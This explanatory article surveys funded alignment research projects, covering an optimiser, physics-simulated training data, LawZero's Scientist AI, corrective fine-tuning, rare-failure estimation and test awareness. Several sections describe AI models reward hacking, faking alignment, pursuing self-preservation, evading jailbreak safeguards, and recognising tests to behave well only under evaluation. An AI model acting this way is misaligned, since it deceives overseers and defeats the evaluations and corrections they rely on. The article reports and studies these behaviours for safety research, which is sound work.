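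Until recently, ECD did badly on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Shortly before the award, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) proposed an explanation and a fix in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, with funding from the Simons Foundation's programmes. Transformers compare pieces of text using two sets of weights, and rotating both sets together leaves the output unchanged. ECD can use part of its fixed energy on these useless rotations. Silverstein and colleagues added random offsets, redrawn for each batch of data, so that a rotation changes the output.

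They tested the fix on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. ECD's best loss on held-out text fell from 3.93 to 3.35, close to the 3.33 of SOAP, the best of the other optimisers. The gain almost disappeared when they replaced one component, the activation function, with a more common one. ECD then reached 3.17 without the fix and improved by only 0.03 with it. The fix produced no statistically significant improvement on logic puzzles.

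The funded project will test ECD and this fix at a larger scale. It would have to show that the gain also appears in standard architectures, and that large networks mix fast enough for the formula to hold. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (2025) already applied ECD to a physics problem where results varied too much between random starts. Predicting the outcome of training a language model is a much bigger step.

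AISI also wants to know whether ECD can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", the question that matters most for alignment. The formula alone doesn't provide this steering, because it gives the same probability density to any two settings with the same loss. If an aligned and a misaligned model do equally well in training, ECD is more likely to produce the one with more low-loss settings around it. If simpler solutions have more such settings, as many researchers suspect, ECD would favour the misaligned model. De Luca and Silverstein note that a version of ECD can be designed to produce a chosen distribution, but using that for alignment would first require a measurable quantity that distinguishes the two models.

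### Training data with a known structure

Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is working on the data rather than the optimiser. Researchers who study how networks learn often use very simple artificial data because nobody can write down the true structure of internet text. Kahn proposes simulated data from high-energy particle physics as a middle ground. These data are complicated, but the researcher chooses the settings of the program that generates them, such as the mass of a particle.

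This lets researchers check what a network has learned. They could train it on simulated collisions without giving it the particle's mass, then look for the mass in its internal activity. If the mass is there, the network has learned something about how the data was generated. If the network predicts well without representing the mass, it has probably learned a shortcut that might fail on collisions unlike those in training.

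Kahn also wants to study scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as data, computing power or model size grows. With simulated data, a researcher can change one property at a time and see whether the error falls faster or slower. The project would succeed if it could predict this pattern from the data's known structure before training starts. The predictions might not hold for language, which is not generated from a short list of physical settings, so the project would need to test them separately on text.

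## Projects that build, correct and test AI models

LawZero wants to build an AI system that can learn from web text without copying its errors or its writers' motives. Unlike Kahn's simulated collisions, this text doesn't come with a known truth. Three other projects start from the kinds of models that companies already sell. They study whether more training can correct a model after release, how to estimate failures too rare to show up in testing, and how informative a safety test is if the model recognises it.

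### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero and sits on the fund's advisory board, calls the proposed system Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained to imitate people can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for results can push it towards deception and power-seeking. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it, with no goals of its own. According to UK AISI, the funded project covers two parts of the design: a way to track where web data comes from and how far to trust it, and a pair of components that propose and check hypotheses.

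LawZero uses the term "contextualisation" for this tracking, which turns a piece of text into a record of who said what, when and where. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Only measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs enter the data as facts. For any other claim, the system has to estimate whether it is true while also looking for other reasons someone might have made it.

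Knowing the source matters because repetition is weak evidence. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, and a favourable report is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. One report raises the chance to 25%. Ten independent reports would raise it above 99.9%, but ten websites copying one press release should leave it at 25%.

How to do this for the whole web is still an open question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements that contextualisation must meet but does not provide a finished algorithm. Sorting mistakes could be serious, because the system would treat a false claim as true if it were filed as a fact.

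One component, a generator, proposes hypotheses in ordinary language, and the other, an estimator, gives the probability of each. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will fail this year, and the generator suggests that the steel may have corroded. The estimator puts the probability of corrosion at 20%, and the chance of failure at 30% with corrosion and 1% without it. The overall chance of failure is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. An engineer can see that most of the risk comes from corrosion and inspect the steel.

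Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be trustworthy, because the estimator checks its proposals. The estimator must be trustworthy, and written reasons are only a partial safeguard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words.

This is why LawZero wants to minimise the estimator's agency. Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into the range of actions a system can take, its tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. A chess program, for example, favours winning over losing, while a weather model predicts the weather without favouring any outcome. LawZero wants the estimator to be as intelligent as possible, but restricts its actions to giving probabilities and tries to keep it from acquiring preferences.

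To do that, developers must never train or select the estimator based on the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. An AI rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could similarly learn to make them come true. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions by how well they did after release. The second restriction would be a real sacrifice for a company that improves its products by watching customers use them.

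In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument that training under this rule is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The central result of Bengio and colleagues is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

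The proof takes a few lines, and its result depends almost entirely on R and C, which the paper argues are small but does not measure. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and C should be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. R must be small even among random networks that predict well, and it is harder to believe that these are harmless than that networks that know nothing are. Random initialisation almost never produces a network that predicts well, so researchers can't simply sample such networks and count the harmful ones.

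The result also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also states these limits and says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

The exclusion of agents matters because the main practical objection to Scientist AI has been that people want agents. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio responded that in the short term, companies could use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks an existing agent's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Later, LawZero would build an agent from the predictor by asking which action would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

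The guardrail seems the stronger half of this reply because it needs only predictions. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that the predictor has misjudged. Bengio proposes to address this by having the predictor estimate the reliability of each answer and reject questions where that estimate is low. That may work, but the July result does not cover it.

The LessWrong forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might propose a plan that includes building an agent to do the work. LawZero's design would check each answer before releasing it, comparing the risk of harm if the system gave the answer with the risk if it stayed silent. To prevent this problem, the check would have to recognise the dangerous step in a useful medical plan.

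The project would succeed if a model trained this way matched ordinary models in accuracy and still gave correct answers when its training text was full of a popular falsehood. Doing this at the scale of the leading models would cost billions, according to Wiblin, who conducted the interview. He also reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, far more than the fund's usual maximum grant of £1 million. Progress on Scientist AI is therefore weak evidence of what the Alignment Project's money achieved.

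### Correcting a model after release

Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying the use of further training to correct deployed models that misbehave, which is the repair most developers would try first. Brooks's two examples of such misbehaviour are reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

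Kong's method is online fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples that arrive while people are using it. Kong is studying whether developers can rely on this to remove behaviour that resists correction, and how to do it with few examples. The number of examples matters because useful ones may be rare. If a model misbehaves only in a certain kind of conversation, and that kind makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 200 conversations would contain two of them on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none. Developers could collect more of these conversations if they knew what triggered the misbehaviour, but they often won't know.

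Recent work by other groups on emergent misalignment gives some reason for optimism. Brooks and Amii use the term broadly, for problems that develop after deployment. Researchers usually use it for cases where training a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In an example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, while stopping at step 8 preserved both the new skill and the good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that researchers have already found several ways to realign such models quickly.

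These cases are probably easier than Kong's. The researchers caused the misalignment themselves with brief training, so they knew its source and what to look for. If a behaviour is harder to remove, a model might learn to avoid it only in situations similar to those used to correct it. Its answers would then improve on every example the developers checked, but the behaviour would return elsewhere.

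A successful project could specify how many examples bring the failure rate below a given level, and under what conditions. Showing that no practical number is enough would also be useful. According to Brooks, either corrective training is a trustworthy safety mechanism or developers need more fundamental safeguards.

The main difficulty is that statistical guarantees usually assume future cases resemble those in the sample. A model that behaves well whenever it detects corrective training breaks this assumption. It gives the developers nothing to correct, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

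### Estimating very rare failures

Bei Jiang, also at the University of Alberta, works on failures that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. Brooks lists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), evasion of policies and subtle safety violations as examples. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

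Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, using only tests without a failure. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The developer needs this to be no more than 5% when p is one in a million:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p = 3,000,000

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tests would take about three million tests without a failure. A million would be too few, because a model that fails once in a million would still pass them all 37% of the time. If one test failed, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million, with no further failures.

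Comparing models is harder still. If one model fails once in a million conversations and another fails twice, they would be expected to fail three and six times in three million test conversations each. The worse model would fail no more often than the better one in about one in five such comparisons. This is why Brooks writes that rare failures make it impossible to compare models or set safety standards.

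Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. One of these, splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. Suppose that to give dangerous instructions, a model must first engage with a harmful request, then give partial details, then complete them. If each step follows in 1 of every 100 cases that reach it, the overall rate is 1 in a million.

A researcher could run 10,000 conversations and save the hundred or so in which the model engages. Another 10,000 runs, restarted from those saved conversations, would produce about a hundred with partial details. A final 10,000, restarted from that second group, would show how often the model completes the instructions. If all 30,000 runs were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 17%. Ordinary testing would need about 34 million runs to be as precise. In practice, restarted conversations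 share their beginnings, so the method saves fewer runs than this.

Splitting works only if the researcher can recognise a conversation on its way to failure. If some failures happen without passing through the chosen steps, the estimate will be too low. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that designing a measure of progress towards failure already requires detailed knowledge of what failures look like, and tries to learn the measure from data instead. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are more likely to end in failure, and devote more of the testing to those. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

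Another tool, importance sampling, tests risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for the difference. If a tester picks one kind of prompt 10,000 times as often as users write it, each failure on such a prompt counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The tester has to know the correction factor and include every kind of prompt that causes failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often finds no failures, so the estimate is zero. A developer could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the model is safe.

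Both of these tools rely on a theory of how failures happen, unlike the three million ordinary tests, and their estimates can be badly wrong if that theory is wrong. A good check would be to estimate a failure rate such as 1 in 10,000 from a few runs and then measure it directly. Jiang's project would succeed if its estimates passed such checks across different models and kinds of failure. Even then, using the method to estimate rates of one in a million would assume that the rarer failures arise in similar ways.

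Every method also needs a realistic mix of users. Suppose a model never fails with ordinary users, but one user in 1,000 is trying to break it and succeeds in 1% of attempts. If all users send the same number of requests, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times the target. A tester who sampled only requests from ordinary users would never see a failure.

Brooks wrote in February 2026 that language model evaluators underused these tools. That month, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) described the field as in its infancy, but several groups have since published methods. Jiang's plan for a unified framework could still be valuable, because developers now have to choose between methods that fail in different ways. Neither Jiang's project nor Kong's appears to have produced a paper yet.

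### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well in three million tests may still behave differently outside them. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Their two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers. Abdelnabi leads a research group on safe AI agents, Andriushchenko one on evaluating such agents, and Geiping one on whether technical safety measures are feasible.

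Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will then measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Corrective training that made the model better at recognising tests would also look like an improvement in its behaviour.

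Detecting a test is harmless if the model still answers as it would answer a real question. Researchers therefore have to measure both whether a model can tell test questions from real ones and whether it answers them differently as a result.

The ELLIS Institute plans to release four kinds of open tools:

- benchmarks, to measure test awareness in different models
- probing methods, which look for signs of it in a model's internal activity, even if the model writes nothing about a test
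- recipes for training model organisms, which are models with a deliberately created flaw
- steering code, which changes a model's internal activity to make it act as if it were not in a test

Researchers can use model organisms to check the other tools, because if they have trained a model to behave differently in tests, they know what a good probe should find. A probe that works on such a model may still miss test awareness that arose by itself, because the two may look different inside the network. Publishing the benchmarks could also make later models better at recognising tests, since those models may be trained on them.

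The team also plans to apply its work to AI systems that do AI research. Developers increasingly want to use AI to help align later systems, and a model that did careful safety research only when it detected that it was being evaluated could undermine that effort.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that test awareness is a real problem but does not establish how common it is. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems detect when they are being tested and behave differently to pass. He gave no rate, and he only presumed that they do this to preserve themselves. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem as evidence that models adjust their behaviour, but that study came out before the award. Any single rate would also be hard to interpret, because it would depend on the model, how realistic the tests were, and whether researchers counted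 only what the model wrote or also signs in its internal activity.

A related experiment by LawZero suggests a difficulty for steering, because models may be able to detect it. Researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers prompted the models to look for a disturbance, so the result does not show that a model would notice one without being asked.

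Steering also changes internal activity. If models can detect that too, steering meant to hide a test could reveal it. The noise that Bergemann and colleagues suggest using to expose hidden abilities could have the same problem. The Tübingen project would have strong evidence for its tools if a steered model behaved in tests as the same model does in real use. To check this, the researchers would need records of real use in which the model had no reason to suspect a test.
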